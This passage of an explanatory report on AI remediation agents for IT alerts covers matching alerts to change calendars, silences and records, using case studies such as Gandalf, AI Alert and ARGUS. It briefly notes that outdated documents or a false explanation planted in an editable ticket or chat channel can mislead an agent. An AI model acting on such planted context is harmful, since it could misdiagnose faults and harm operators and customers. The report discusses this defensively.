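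The most useful figure for a remediation agent would be the share of alerts that come from legitimate activity it has not seen before, but none of these studies measured it. The supercomputing centre's data give only a hint, with about 139,000 alerts (2% of the benign triggers) that simply reported new address ranges or machines on the network. That count leaves out new tools, jobs and customers, whose alerts are counted in other categories or are among the 24% that nobody could explain.

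## Checking an alert against the change calendar

When an alert arrives, a remediation agent can check the change calendar for planned work that might explain it. If a database stops responding at one in the morning, for example, the calendar may show that an engineer took it offline. The check takes little effort, but a match doesn't rule out a real fault, because planned work is also one of the main causes of faults.

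### What a change record holds

A change record describes one alteration to a running system, such as a software release, a new setting or a replacement disk. Hwang and colleagues list its usual fields, including the purpose of the change, the team responsible, the start and end dates, the machines or programs affected, and a backout plan for undoing the work. After the work, someone adds a closure code to show whether the change succeeded, failed or caused problems.

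*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) describes how change records work at the Dutch bank ING. An engineer logs the change, the team assesses its risk, and the product's owner approves it. The team then does the work within an agreed period and checks the result. If the change does not work as expected, the team should carry out its rollback or remediation plan. ING's closure codes include "successful with problems" and "cancelled". An agent should therefore check a record's current state as well as its dates, since a change that the team cancelled in the afternoon cannot explain an alert that night.

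Hwang and colleagues' list has no field for a change's expected effect on telemetry, which an engineer may or may not mention in the description. The affected programs can also be hard to identify, because engineers often name them only in free text. Hwang and colleagues' software searches the text for the name of a program image (a packaged version of a program), and then for the image's version tag. If both searches fail, it copies the image from similar past changes. It then links the change to alerts from the same part of the system if the deployment was recent. The copied image is a guess, and it will be wrong when a team that patched one database last month patches a different one this month.

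In this invented example, the orders database has three copies, each normally at 40% load, and a team plans to upgrade one of them. The change record below includes the upgrade's expected effect.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Database team, with the name of the engineer on duty |
| Systems | db-3, one of the three copies |
| Start and end | 01:00 to 02:00 |
| Expected effect | db-3 stops answering, load on the other two copies rises to about 60%, and no customer request fails |
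| Rollback plan | Start db-3 on the old version and let it catch up |

### Windows, freezes, logs and silences

Organizations keep several kinds of record that can explain an alert, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Record | What it contains | What an agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance window | A period when a team may work on certain systems | Someone has permission to work, but may not have started |
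| Change freeze | A period when changes are barred | A new release would be a surprise |
| Deployment log | Which software went to which machines, and when | A change happened, whether or not anyone approved it |
| Alert silence | A rule that stops notifications for certain alerts | Someone did not want a notification about this alert |

Change Calendar, a tool from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, covers the first two. An "open by default" calendar permits actions except during its events, so each event is a freeze. A "closed by default" calendar permits actions only during its events, so each event is a window. An agent that doesn't check the calendar's type could mistake a freeze for a window, or the reverse. Software can request the calendar's current state, its state at a given time, or the time of its next change.

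The calendar's state, "open" or "closed", shows only whether actions are allowed, not what is happening. The reason for a freeze can be more useful to an agent. AWS suggests freezes for conferences and marketing promotions, when a company expects high demand, and for holidays, when few administrators are available. A surge in traffic is much less surprising during a promotion than during a holiday freeze, though the calendar is closed in both cases.

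A freeze may also restrict the agent itself. AWS's *Implement change controls for Automation* describes a setting that lets accounts run automated procedures only when the calendar allows it. AWS's *Adding Change Calendar dependencies to Automation runbooks* explains how engineers can also add the check to a single procedure, so that it continues only if the calendar is open. A freeze meant to protect a product launch from risky releases could then stop an agent from restarting a service that fails during the launch, unless the operators have arranged an exception for repairs.

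An engineer can create a silence in Alertmanager, the part of the open-source monitoring system Prometheus that sends alerts to people and other software. Each silence has a set period and a set of matchers, which are conditions that an alert must meet. During that period, Alertmanager sends no notification for any alert that meets them all. It also supports inhibition, which mutes some alerts while a related one is firing. For example, an alert that a whole cluster is unreachable can mute all the others about that cluster. Unlike a silence, which depends on what a person expected when they wrote it, inhibition depends on something the monitoring has detected.

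A silence stops an alert's notifications, but monitoring continues. According to *Configure silences*, from the documentation for Grafana, another widely used monitoring product, the alert rules keep running and the alerts still appear on screen. An agent that starts work only when it receives a notification will miss a silenced alert. An agent that reads the list of active alerts will find it, so engineers can sleep through planned maintenance while the agent keeps checking that the work is going as expected.

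Grafana recommends silences for both maintenance and incident response. A silence on db-3 might mean that the team expected the alert, or that people are already repairing a real fault and want to stop the notifications. An agent should be reluctant to interfere in either case, but it should record a novel benign event only if the team expected the alert.

### Four tests for a match

It is not enough to find a change that happened at about the same time as the alert. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, counted more than 300 deployments a day at Microsoft's Azure cloud, and about 45% of its clusters received more than one in a day. At that rate, an agent will often find a recent change whether or not it had anything to do with the alert. Four tests narrow the search:

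1. **Time.** Did the signal begin after the work started? If it was already present, it probably has another cause. Some effects appear late, so a signal that begins after the work ends can still pass.
2. **Systems.** Does the alert come from a system listed in the record, or from one that depends on it?
3. **Effect.** Is the disturbance of the expected kind, and roughly the expected size?
4. **Duration.** Has the signal lasted no longer than the work should take?

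Suppose db-3 stops answering at 01:00. The agent checks the alert against the record at 01:12 and again at 02:25.

| Test | At 01:12 | At 02:25 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Pass: began at 01:00, as planned | Pass: the same start time |
| Systems | Pass: only db-3 is unreachable | Pass: still only db-3 |
| Effect | Pass: the other copies are at 58% load, with no failed requests | Pass: no change |
| Duration | Pass: 12 minutes of a planned 60 | Fail: 85 minutes |

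At 01:12 the alert matches the record, and the agent has no reason to touch db-3. By 02:25 the maintenance has overrun. If the team set a silence for the planned hour, it expired at 02:00, and Alertmanager may then have sent its first notification about db-3. If the agent dated the problem from that notification, db-3 would appear to have failed just after the maintenance was due to end, so the agent should use the alert's start time instead.

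The upgrade may be slow, it may have failed, or the engineer may have finished and forgotten to put db-3 back into service. Restarting db-3 would help in the last case, but could corrupt the data if the upgrade is still running. The telemetry may look the same in all three cases, so the agent should check whether the record is still open and contact the engineer named in it.

The overrun is also more serious than the lack of failed requests suggests. The two remaining copies are doing the work of three, and if one fails, the last would need to run at 120% of its capacity, a risk the team accepted for one hour.

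An alert can also fail only the effect test. If 2% of customer requests had been failing at 01:12, the maintenance would probably have been the cause. The agent would have found the explanation for the alert, but the failures would still have been a fault because the team had planned for none.

### Why a match does not rule out a fault

A simple calculation shows how much a calendar entry should affect an agent's diagnosis of a burst of errors. Suppose that in an hour with no listed change, the probability of a burst is 0.001 from a fault and 0.001 from a benign cause. In an hour with a listed deployment, the probability is 0.02 from a fault and 0.30 from a benign cause, since programs often refuse connections briefly while they restart. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the small chance that both causes occur in the same hour.

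P(fault | alert, no listed change) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.001) = 50%

P(fault | alert, deployment) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30) ≈ 6%

An alert during a deployment is much less likely to be a fault, so it may seem sensible to ignore such alerts. But faults are 20 times as frequent during deployments. The low percentage comes from the even larger increase in benign alerts. If deployments take up 100 of every 1,000 hours, the expected numbers are:

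| | Hours | Faults | Benign alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 100 | 2 | 30 |
| No listed change | 900 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A rule that suppresses every alert during deployments would remove 30 of the 30.9 benign alerts (97%), but it would also hide 2 of the 2.9 faults (69%). Engineers would notice the drop in alerts immediately, but might not learn about the hidden faults until customers complained. An alert that a calendar entry explains can still indicate a real fault, and faults are most common during deployments, when this rule would hide them.

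The effect test keeps most of the benefit at a lower cost. Suppose that 95% of the benign bursts during deployments are of the expected kind and size, and that 20% of the faults happen to look the same. Then:

P(fault | deployment, expected effect) = (0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 1.4%

P(fault | deployment, unexpected effect) = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 52%

An agent that sets aside only the bursts with the expected effect would investigate 3.1 alerts per 100 deployment hours instead of 32, and would still look into 80% of the faults. This works only if someone has recorded the expected effect, which change records often omit.

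### How many outages changes cause

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system but gives no data for the figure. Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues cite Google for the same number. *Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) also puts the share at about 70%, and at 54% for the Chinese internet company Baidu, without giving a source for either. The 70% figure is therefore better treated as one company's rule of thumb than as three separate findings.

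The Google chapter also lists new kinds of user traffic among the changes that cause outages. A calendar with only software releases would miss such traffic and the first quarterly billing run.

Few changes cause an outage, even if most outages come from changes. Kapel and colleagues examined 175,000 changes that ING closed between November 2022 and October 2023, and linked about 2.4% of them to an incident in the bank's two highest priority levels. This is close to the 0.02 in the calculation, but it is a rate per change rather than per hour and excludes minor faults. The researchers counted a link only if the incident ticket named the change as the cause, so the true share may be higher.

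A planned change's risk score may not reliably show whether the change will go wrong. ING's software scores each planned change using fixed rules, but only 4% of the changes with a high score led to a serious incident. The score's AUC, the chance that a harmful change receives a higher score than a harmless one, was 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best machine-learning model in the study reached an AUC of 0.71, but only 5% of the changes it flagged were harmful. A low score is therefore weak grounds for dismissing an alert. Familiar work can also go wrong, and one of the incidents followed a routine monthly patch.

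### Tracing failures to rollouts at Microsoft

When several changes overlap, an agent also needs to identify the likely cause, or it may reverse the wrong change. Gandalf, in use at Azure by 2018, was an early system for making this judgement automatically. It monitored software rollouts for faults, identified the rollout responsible, and signalled the deployment software to stop it if the damage was serious enough. Newer systems exist, but Li and colleagues published Gandalf's method in unusual detail, and the method expresses the time and systems tests as calculations.

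Gandalf first groups error messages into fault types and flags a type when its count is more than four standard deviations from a forecast. Each fault then votes for the components deployed on the same machine before it occurred. It vetoes components deployed after it, because they cannot have caused it. Gandalf adds up the votes and vetoes across machines and calculates a score for each pair of fault type and component:

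score = Σ wᵢ · log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

Pᵢ is the number of votes within time window i, and B is the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before deployment. The windows are 1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole period since deployment, with weights wᵢ of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults soon after a rollout count most. The formula uses only windows with more votes than vetoes. Suppose a fault gets 20 votes in the first hour. If it has 1 veto, the fraction is 20/2 = 10, and its logarithm adds to the blame. If it has 15 vetoes, the fraction is 6/16 and its logarithm is negative, so the rollout gets little blame for a fault that was already common before it.

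Gandalf then tests location by calculating what share of the machines with the fault had it while they were receiving the rollout. If the share is below 80%, it drops the rollout as a suspected cause. Otherwise, it attributes the fault to the component with the highest time score. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases decides whether to stop the rollout, based on how many machines, clusters and customers the fault has reached.

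The location test improved precision more than the vetoes did. Li and colleagues report that adding the test raised precision by 77%, while removing the vetoes lowered it by 8.7%. When many rollouts overlap in time, several will fit the timing of any one fault, but fewer will also have reached the affected machines.

Gandalf also let engineers record expected effects by giving each fault type a weight from 0 to 100, with a default of 1. An update to the machines' base operating system is supposed to reboot them, so engineers could set the weight of reboots to 0 for that update. Doing so is much narrower than silencing all alerts from a machine, since a crash or a network fault during the same update would still count. It could still hide a machine that reboots over and over, unless another signal reveals it. Engineers rarely set any weight to 0, for fear of missing real problems.

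In the part of Azure that runs customers' virtual machines, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures over eight months in 2018, with a precision of 92.4%. Li and colleagues report a recall of 100%, meaning that no bad rollout caused a high-impact incident. For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf made decisions on more than 1,200 regional deployments. It raised 39 incidents, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real problems. The paper reports a recall of 99.8% for this group, but catching 37 of 39 problems would normally be a recall of about 95%. The higher number seems to be the share of approved deployments that were sound.

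Some of the mistakes came from delayed effects. In one case, a faulty update to a background program deleted an important folder, but no errors appeared until a customer updated the operating system on a virtual machine and that update tried to access the missing folder. Gandalf attributed the errors to the customer's update. A remediation agent that acted on that diagnosis would have reversed a healthy change and left the faulty one in place.

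The people who own a change can be wrong about it too. Gandalf stopped an update to a service that handles requests for virtual machines while errors were appearing in a different component. The team said from experience that the errors were unrelated to the update, and the release manager bypassed the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage of the rollout, and this time the team investigated and found that the update was at fault. An agent that asks the owner about an alert should treat the answer as evidence and keep checking.

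### The Google Cloud outage of June 2019

On 2 June 2019, planned maintenance at one Google site disrupted the company's network across much of the United States and parts of Canada and South America. Google Cloud's incident report (2019) traces the outage to two normally harmless misconfigurations and a software bug.

Google's maintenance software usually moves programs off the affected machines or pauses them until the work is over. Under one wrong setting, it would instead stop the programs that control the network. Another wrong setting made the systems that run those programs eligible for a rare type of maintenance. A bug then let the software stop several independent groups of machines at once, even in different locations.

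The maintenance started at 11:45 Pacific time. The network kept running for several minutes without its control programs, as Google had designed it to. Then routes between sites began to disappear, and the remaining ones became congested. Google's engineers received an alert two minutes after the failure began, but they didn't find the cause and halt the maintenance software until 13:01. The control programs had also lost their configuration data, which engineers had to rebuild. Full service returned at 16:10.

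An agent that checked only the time would have found a close match, since the trouble began within minutes of approved maintenance. But the systems test would have failed, because the work was at one site and the alerts came from several regions. The effect test would also have failed, since routine maintenance at one site should not make whole regions unreachable.

The maintenance was the cause despite these failed tests, so it would also have been wrong to dismiss it as irrelevant. Restarting customers' machines would not have helped while the network's control programs were down. When a change matches an alert in time but not in systems or effect, the work may have gone beyond its plan, and the agent should consider whether someone needs to stop it.

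The congestion also disrupted Google's own debugging tools. A change calendar could become unreachable in the same way, so an agent should treat a failed lookup as missing information, not as proof that nothing was planned.

### Changes that nobody records

An empty calendar is good evidence that nothing was changed only if people record their changes. *IT Pros Make Undocumented Changes, Chaos Ensues* (Koerth, 2014) reports a survey in which 57% of IT professionals had made changes without recording them, and up to 40% of organizations had no formal change controls. The survey covered 577 people, according to Housing Technology's *Netwrix report on IT changes*. APMdigest's *2 out of 3 IT Pros Put Systems at Risk of Downtime* gives a figure of 66% for large enterprises in another survey. The 2014 survey is old, and Netwrix, the company behind it, sells software that tracks changes. The 57%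 and 66% figures also measure how many people or companies make unrecorded changes at all. An agent would need the share of changes that go unrecorded, which could be far smaller.

Suppose that just 5% of the hours with no listed change contain an unlisted deployment. With the same probabilities as before, the chance of a fault in an hour with no listed change is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195, and the chance of a benign burst is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.01595. Only about 11% of alerts in these hours would then be faults, down from 50%. An agent that assumed its calendar was complete would start far too many repairs.

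Even when change records exist, they can be too incomplete to search. At ING, which works under strict banking rules, only half the change tickets named the product involved, and data on software releases were available for 23.1% of changes. In earlier work at the bank, Kapel, Cruz and colleagues (2024) studied how to link incidents to the changes that caused them. They argue in *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes* that poor data are the main obstacle to using AI for this, and that organizations need to put more value on filling in tickets properly.

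Deployment logs avoid part of the problem because software writes them automatically. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe agents at Google that search production change logs and recent rollouts as soon as an alert fires, usually within about two minutes, and attach the results to the alert. These logs can show a release that nobody put on the calendar, but they are unlikely to show a command an engineer typed directly into a machine, or work by an outside supplier. In another incident report, Google Cloud describes two clusters that ran on backup generators while the local electricity company did planned maintenance on a substation. The agent would need a notice from the electricity company to know about that work in advance.

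## Using what the organization knows

A change calendar covers work that an organization does on its own systems. Many legitimate surprises start elsewhere, with a customer, the marketing department or a public holiday, and nobody files a change record for them. Usually somebody knew about the event in advance and wrote it down, so a remediation agent needs to be able to search those notes.

### Events that no change calendar lists

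| Event | How it looks in telemetry | Where an agent could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing campaign | Traffic jumps minutes after an email goes out | The marketing team's schedule or launch plan |
| Customer's data import | One account writes far more data than usual | A support ticket or the account manager's notes |
| Load test | A few addresses send thousands of near-identical requests | The testing tool's schedule or the team's chat channel |
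| Public holiday | Traffic from one country halves | A list of holidays by country |
| Engineer repairing another fault | Someone runs unusual commands on a live machine | The ticket for that incident |

These sources differ in how much notice they give. An agent can have a list of public holidays years in advance, but the only record of a load test may be a chat message sent ten minutes earlier.

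The evidence for one event can also be spread across several systems. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes synthetic security logs with legitimate activity that resembles an attack, such as service launches, nightly backups and engineers responding to incidents. Each simulated incident response produces 20 to 70 events across six log sources, including the page that called the engineer, the emergency access linked to an incident, and the commands on live machines. An agent that reads only the command log sees the suspicious commands but misses the page and the access record that explain them.

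### From an alert to an explanation

Suppose an alert at 14:05 reports slow writes on the orders database. A retail chain has just become a customer and is importing ten years of old orders.

The agent first has to decide what to search for. The alert contains only the database, the metric and the time, and a search for "orders database slow" would return every past slowdown. The agent checks the logs and finds that one account is sending 90% of the writes. It then searches for that account's name and finds the support ticket about the import.

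*Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) describes an agent for Adobe's online shop that works in a similar order. The agent takes the affected service and any session or request identifiers from the alert, retrieves the matching logs, and follows the identifiers through other services. Based on the causes it suspects, it then decides which runbooks (written repair procedures), internal wikis or deployment records to search. Over twelve weeks and 250 alerts, it identified the faulty component 88% of the time, compared with 82% for engineers on similar earlier alerts. Searching only the sources related to a suspected cause saves time, but an agent that suspects a code fault may never open the support tickets.

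Agents may also fail to consult a useful source. In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), a study of agents for industrial equipment, the models could search a journal of operating lessons but did so in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. On two tasks, removing the relevant lesson from the agents' standing instructions lowered their scores from 0.89 to 0.64 and from 1.02 to 0.86. Pasting the journal entry into the prompt restored the scores. The entries included what people had learned after the incident, so they contained part of the answer. Still, it seems safer to run the basic searches automatically than to leave them to the model.

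The next step is to test the results for relevance and date. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KRCA*, give a formula for this from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company with more than 200,000 small services. It scores each past incident against the current alert:

score = 0.5 · (match of service names) + 0.2 · (match of metric names) + 0.3 · e^(−λ · age)

The last term shrinks as a record ages, at a rate set by λ. This suits faults, because an old fix may no longer apply, but it penalizes records of annual events. Suppose each match runs from 0 to 1 and the age term halves every 30 days. During an annual sale, the record of last year's sale matches on both service and metric and scores 0.70. A fault from last week on the same service, with a different metric, scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.76, and ranks higher. For planned events, an agent should check whether the record covers the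 time of the alert, regardless of the record's age.

Finally, the agent weighs the explanation against telemetry, which requires knowing how often each signal looks abnormal when nothing is wrong. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) examines a banking system with 136 injected faults. Two of the system's components showed "high latency" in 97–98% of the periods without a fault. That flag is therefore almost no evidence of a fault in either component, because even if it appeared in every period with a fault, it would be only about 1.03 times (1/0.97) as likely with a fault as without one.

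The agent can make more useful predictions from the ticket for the import. The extra writes should come from the new customer's account and have begun when the import did. If half of them come from other accounts, the import explains only part of the alert.

### Google's AI Alert

The Google agents that search change logs when an alert fires are part of a system called AI Alert. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, AI Alert also queries monitoring systems, other logs and maps of service dependencies in parallel, before the alert reaches an engineer. It looks for related anomalies and similar past incidents, may suggest a cause, and links its findings to the source data so the engineer can check them. Because AI Alert is read-only, a wrong suggestion can do damage only if a person or another agent, such as AI Operator, acts on it.

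The agent runs its searches in parallel because it has only about two minutes. Six searches of 30 seconds each would take three minutes in sequence but 30 seconds in parallel. However, parallel searches can't use one another's results. In the import example, the ticket search needs the account name from the logs, so the agent needs a second round of searches, which would still fit within the two minutes.

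A related Google tool uses these findings, playbooks and past incidents to give engineers one likely cause and some ways to check it. In a controlled comparison, it reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. The comparison measured speed during declared incidents, not how often the tool stops someone from repairing a healthy service. Papapanagiotou and colleagues name sources for AI Alert that would reveal a feature launch if it involved a rollout, but none that would reveal a marketing campaign.

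### ARGUS

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, August 2026) describes a more detailed design. ARGUS diagnoses alerts from Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines, and posts its report in the team's Slack channel. It can read the cluster's state, metrics, logs and message queues but cannot change them.

Before the investigation starts, ARGUS adds up to three kinds of background to the prompt:

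- **Runbooks.** It selects the three that share the most keywords with the alert. Keywords work well here because Kubernetes alerts have standard names.
- **Past incidents.** It converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves up to three whose cosine similarity to the alert is above 0.55. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction.
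- **Context files.** These hold background on one part of the system, such as what normal delays look like. Fixed rules match them to the alert's labels.

If a search finds nothing, the prompt includes the heading followed by "(none available)" to discourage the model from inventing the missing information. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chooses which live data to request. A separate check rejects any report that lacks the minimum evidence for that type of alert.

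An early version asked the model how confident it was, but the answers varied between runs of the same case. ARGUS now calculates a label from the share of its data requests that succeeded and the number of kinds of background that it found:

| Successful requests | No background | One kind | Two or three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Very low | Low | Low |
| Under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
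| 60% to under 100% | Medium | High | High |
| All | High | High | Very high |

The label is repeatable and easy to audit, but it measures how much evidence ARGUS collected, not whether that evidence supports the diagnosis. A runbook that shares a few words with the alert counts as much as one that describes the exact problem.

Senja and colleagues tested ARGUS by injecting ten faults into a test cluster. It named the right cause in all ten, including three that set off the same alert, and 75 of its 82 data requests succeeded. Reviewers judged eight diagnoses fully correct and the other two partly correct because they lacked detail. Under the published rules, both partly correct diagnoses qualify for the label "very high", while the three cases with failed requests, all fully correct, qualify only for "high". The label therefore did not identify the weaker diagnoses in this test, though ten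 cases are too few to show that it is misleading in general.

The recommended repairs were less reliable. Reviewers rated seven of the ten fully usable, one partly usable and two unusable. One of the unusable repairs would have searched the wrong registry for a missing program image. All six engineers interviewed used the diagnosis to form their first idea of the cause, but they all questioned the repairs. They estimated that ARGUS saved 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar problems and 2 to 5 minutes on routine ones. Three ignored the confidence label or thought it harmful, and one feared that a high label early on would mislead the team.

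The test covered one company, and each scenario ran only once. Every scenario also contained a fault, so the perfect score for naming the cause does not show what ARGUS would do with a customer's import or a load test.

### Measuring diagnosis with and without context

An ablation study removes one part of a system and repeats the test. Few such studies cover operational context, and most of those remove past incidents.

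In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked language models whether short extracts from system logs, half of them normal, were anomalous. Without examples, Mistral-Small called at least 98% of the extracts anomalous on three of the four datasets. Adding the three most similar past extracts to each prompt, with the correct answers, removed most of the extreme results and raised the F1 of another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.57 to 0.70. Patel and colleagues warn that a case with no similar precedent would not benefit, and the first quarterly billing run is such a case.

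At Kuaishou, Jiang and colleagues tested their system on 300 real failures. It ranked the faulty service first in 88% of cases with its memory of past incidents and lessons, and in 81% without it. With a cruder search of that memory, which pooled all the entries and weighted every part of the score equally, the figure was 78%. The researchers say that badly matched cases led the model away from the real cause. The difference between 81% and 78% is only about nine failures, which is weak evidence that poor matches are worse than none, but the cruder search clearly lost the benefit of good matches.

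The way past incidents are recorded also affects how useful they are to an agent. *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis* (2026) covers 1,172 software issues and used another language model to judge the diagnoses. Accuracy was 0.93 with structured records of past incidents and 0.24 with no records. When the researchers split the records into ordinary chunks of text, accuracy was only 0.33, because the splits separated symptoms from their causes. An agent could likewise retrieve "writes slow since 14:00" from a long ticket and miss the later comment that the import was responsible.

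*TraceBench* (2026) tests a different kind of context, an explanation of the system that produced the data. Removing the explanation reduced accuracy by 20 to 32 percentage points. Labelled examples added little when the model already had a good explanation.

*Causely* (2026), written by the company whose product it evaluates, tests agents on a healthy cluster. With the product's map of causes and effects, one agent stopped reporting false incidents and another reported half as many. Without it, agents spent up to 7.2 times as much effort on the healthy cluster as on a real fault. The map describes how services affect one another but not what the organization has planned. None of these studies gave agents a campaign schedule or a customer's ticket and measured whether this stopped them from misdiagnosing legitimate events.

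### How retrieved context can mislead

An organization's documents can be out of date. A runbook might still tell engineers to ignore heavy writes from one account during a migration that ended last year. Search does not reliably filter out such documents. In *HoH* (2025), a test of how outdated information affects retrieval, the search models returned outdated documents more than half the time.

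Outdated documents often lead language models to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. A single outdated document overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The models kept their correct answers more often on software questions than on questions in the other subjects.

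Giving the models the document's date and the current date helped only a little. If the prompt included when the old advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 test cases, and the larger Llama model in at least 47. An entry about a load test should therefore include when the test ends, for example "This test stops at 18:00 on 3 June. Treat similar traffic after that as unexplained."

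**Missing entries.** An empty search result, like an empty change calendar, is weak evidence that nobody planned the event. The query may have missed the record, or the agent may lack permission to read it. One engineer described a real case in which ARGUS correctly found that a program image was unavailable. ARGUS had no access to the company's AWS account, so it could not discover that an automatic clean-up policy had deleted the image, and its report did not mention this lack of access.

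*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), a field study of eight incidents at a large technology company, also reports that access was a bigger obstacle than reasoning. The author directed the agent during ordinary work, without a controlled comparison, so the study describes one person's experience. All seven of ARGUS's failed requests were also due to missing permissions or credentials.

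Suppose an engineer writes in chat that a load test is probably slowing the database. A colleague copies this into the ticket, and software copies the ticket into an incident summary. The agent finds three records that agree, but they all come from the first engineer's guess.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models invented facts, each repeated on several web pages that traced back to one weak source. Seven models presented between 29% and 96% of these claims as established, while the other five presented at most 5% that way. Some of those five were relying on wording that made the original source sound unreliable. When every page used the same neutral wording, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 responded strongly to whether the pages shared one source or had two independent ones. Workplace records are often this neutral, because people tend to drop "probably" when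 they copy a guess into a ticket.

Giving a model the links between the pages was not always enough. With all of those links, GPT-4o-mini still accepted 22 of 30 weak claims, but it accepted none when it was given an explicit verdict on the source. An agent could therefore trace each explanation to its origin in a separate step and pass on the conclusion. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives a strict test for that step, under which two records are independent only if each leads back to an accepted original source and they share no such source. The chat message and the ticket fail this test, though the load-testing tool's own log would pass it.

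Counting each source only once can also discard evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, studied reports that are each right 65% of the time. Starting from even odds, three independent reports that agree give odds of (0.65/0.35)³, about 6.4 to 1, or a probability of 86%. If two of them are copies of the third, the probability is 65%. Three partly related reports can be worth about 1.7 independent ones. When reports from one source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost perfectly followed an instruction to count the source once, and their estimates became less accurate. Two engineers who inspected the same database separately should count for more than one engineer whose message someone copied.

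An agent can wrongly attribute a problem to a known event that affected a different system, because the timing fits and the explanation is familiar. A campaign in Germany can explain extra traffic in Germany, but not failed payments in Canada. A load test on a practice copy of the shop does not explain load on the live one. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) lists early commitment to a single hypothesis among the reasoning failures of language models in cloud diagnosis. In one example, a model settles on high memory use and never considers the network or the disk. The agent should apply the systems test for change records here too, also checking region and account, and keep at least one other explanation open until the record passes.

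An attacker who can write to a ticket or chat channel can supply a false explanation for an event, so an agent should give more weight to sources that few people can edit.

### Intended and harmless

Even a current, accurate and relevant record usually establishes only that someone meant the event to happen. Evidence that the event is harmless has to come from its effects. In the import example, the agent might find the following:

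| Evidence | Was it intended? | Is it harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's ticket announces an import for this afternoon | Yes | Unknown |
| The extra writes come from that customer's account | Fits the ticket | Unknown |
| Other customers' orders are going through normally | Unknown | So far |
| The import needs 900 GB, and the disk has 600 GB free | Unknown | No |

At 60 GB an hour, the disk will fill in ten hours, shortly after midnight, with a third of the import left. The import is legitimate and has done no damage yet, but it will stop the database if nobody intervenes. An agent would miss this if it closed the alert after finding the ticket, or if it checked only whether customers were having trouble at 14:05.

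The ticket still helps in choosing a repair. Restarting the database would interrupt the import without freeing any space. Someone could add storage or ask the customer to pause the import, and the ticket identifies whom to contact.

Evidence of harm can also come from sources other than telemetry. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Detectr, a Google system that groups complaints from social media, support requests and forums to find outages that monitoring missed. A cluster of complaints about slow orders would be a reason to act on the import even if every technical metric looked normal. Few complaints would be weaker evidence that all is well, since customers need time to notice a problem and report it. User reports can also be wrong.

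An unintended event can also be harmless to the service. A load test that someone forgot to stop may run all weekend on spare machines without slowing anything. Its owner should switch it off, but the service needs no repair.

An event that someone intended can also grow larger or last longer than they intended. Suppose a customer's ticket mentions 2 million orders, but a mistake in the import script sends the same orders repeatedly until the database has received 200 million. The account, system and start time all match the ticket, and the customer would confirm that an import is under way, so only the number of orders shows that something has gone wrong.

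## Separating missing knowledge from randomness

A remediation agent can check telemetry, the change calendar and the organization's records and still not know whether an alert indicates a fault. It might assign a 50% probability of a fault to each of two alerts, but for different reasons.

The first is a spike in latency, the time a service takes to answer a request. The orders service had 400 such spikes last year. Engineers traced half of them to faults in the storage system and half to index rebuilds, a harmless kind of database maintenance, and the metrics looked the same in both cases. The agent's 50% estimate is based on many past cases, and another 400 spikes would leave it at about 50%.

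The second alert reports a traffic pattern that the agent has never seen. A page that normally gets almost no visitors is receiving 40,000 requests a minute, all from one network. The cause might be an attack, a program stuck in a loop or a new customer's software. The agent has no similar cases to count, so its 50% estimate is little more than a guess.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that remains given the information the model uses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more information could reduce. The uncertainty is mainly aleatoric for the latency spike and mainly epistemic for the strange traffic. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate 20% from so little data that the estimate itself is doubtful.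 The source of the uncertainty matters to a remediation agent because the agent can often look something up before acting. According to the survey, the source may not matter to someone who has to decide at once.

### Measuring disagreement between models

A common way to separate the two is to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task separately, and see how far their predictions differ. The calculation uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a model gives a fault the probability p, the entropy of its prediction is:

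H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the model is certain. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard decomposition, which is exact:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

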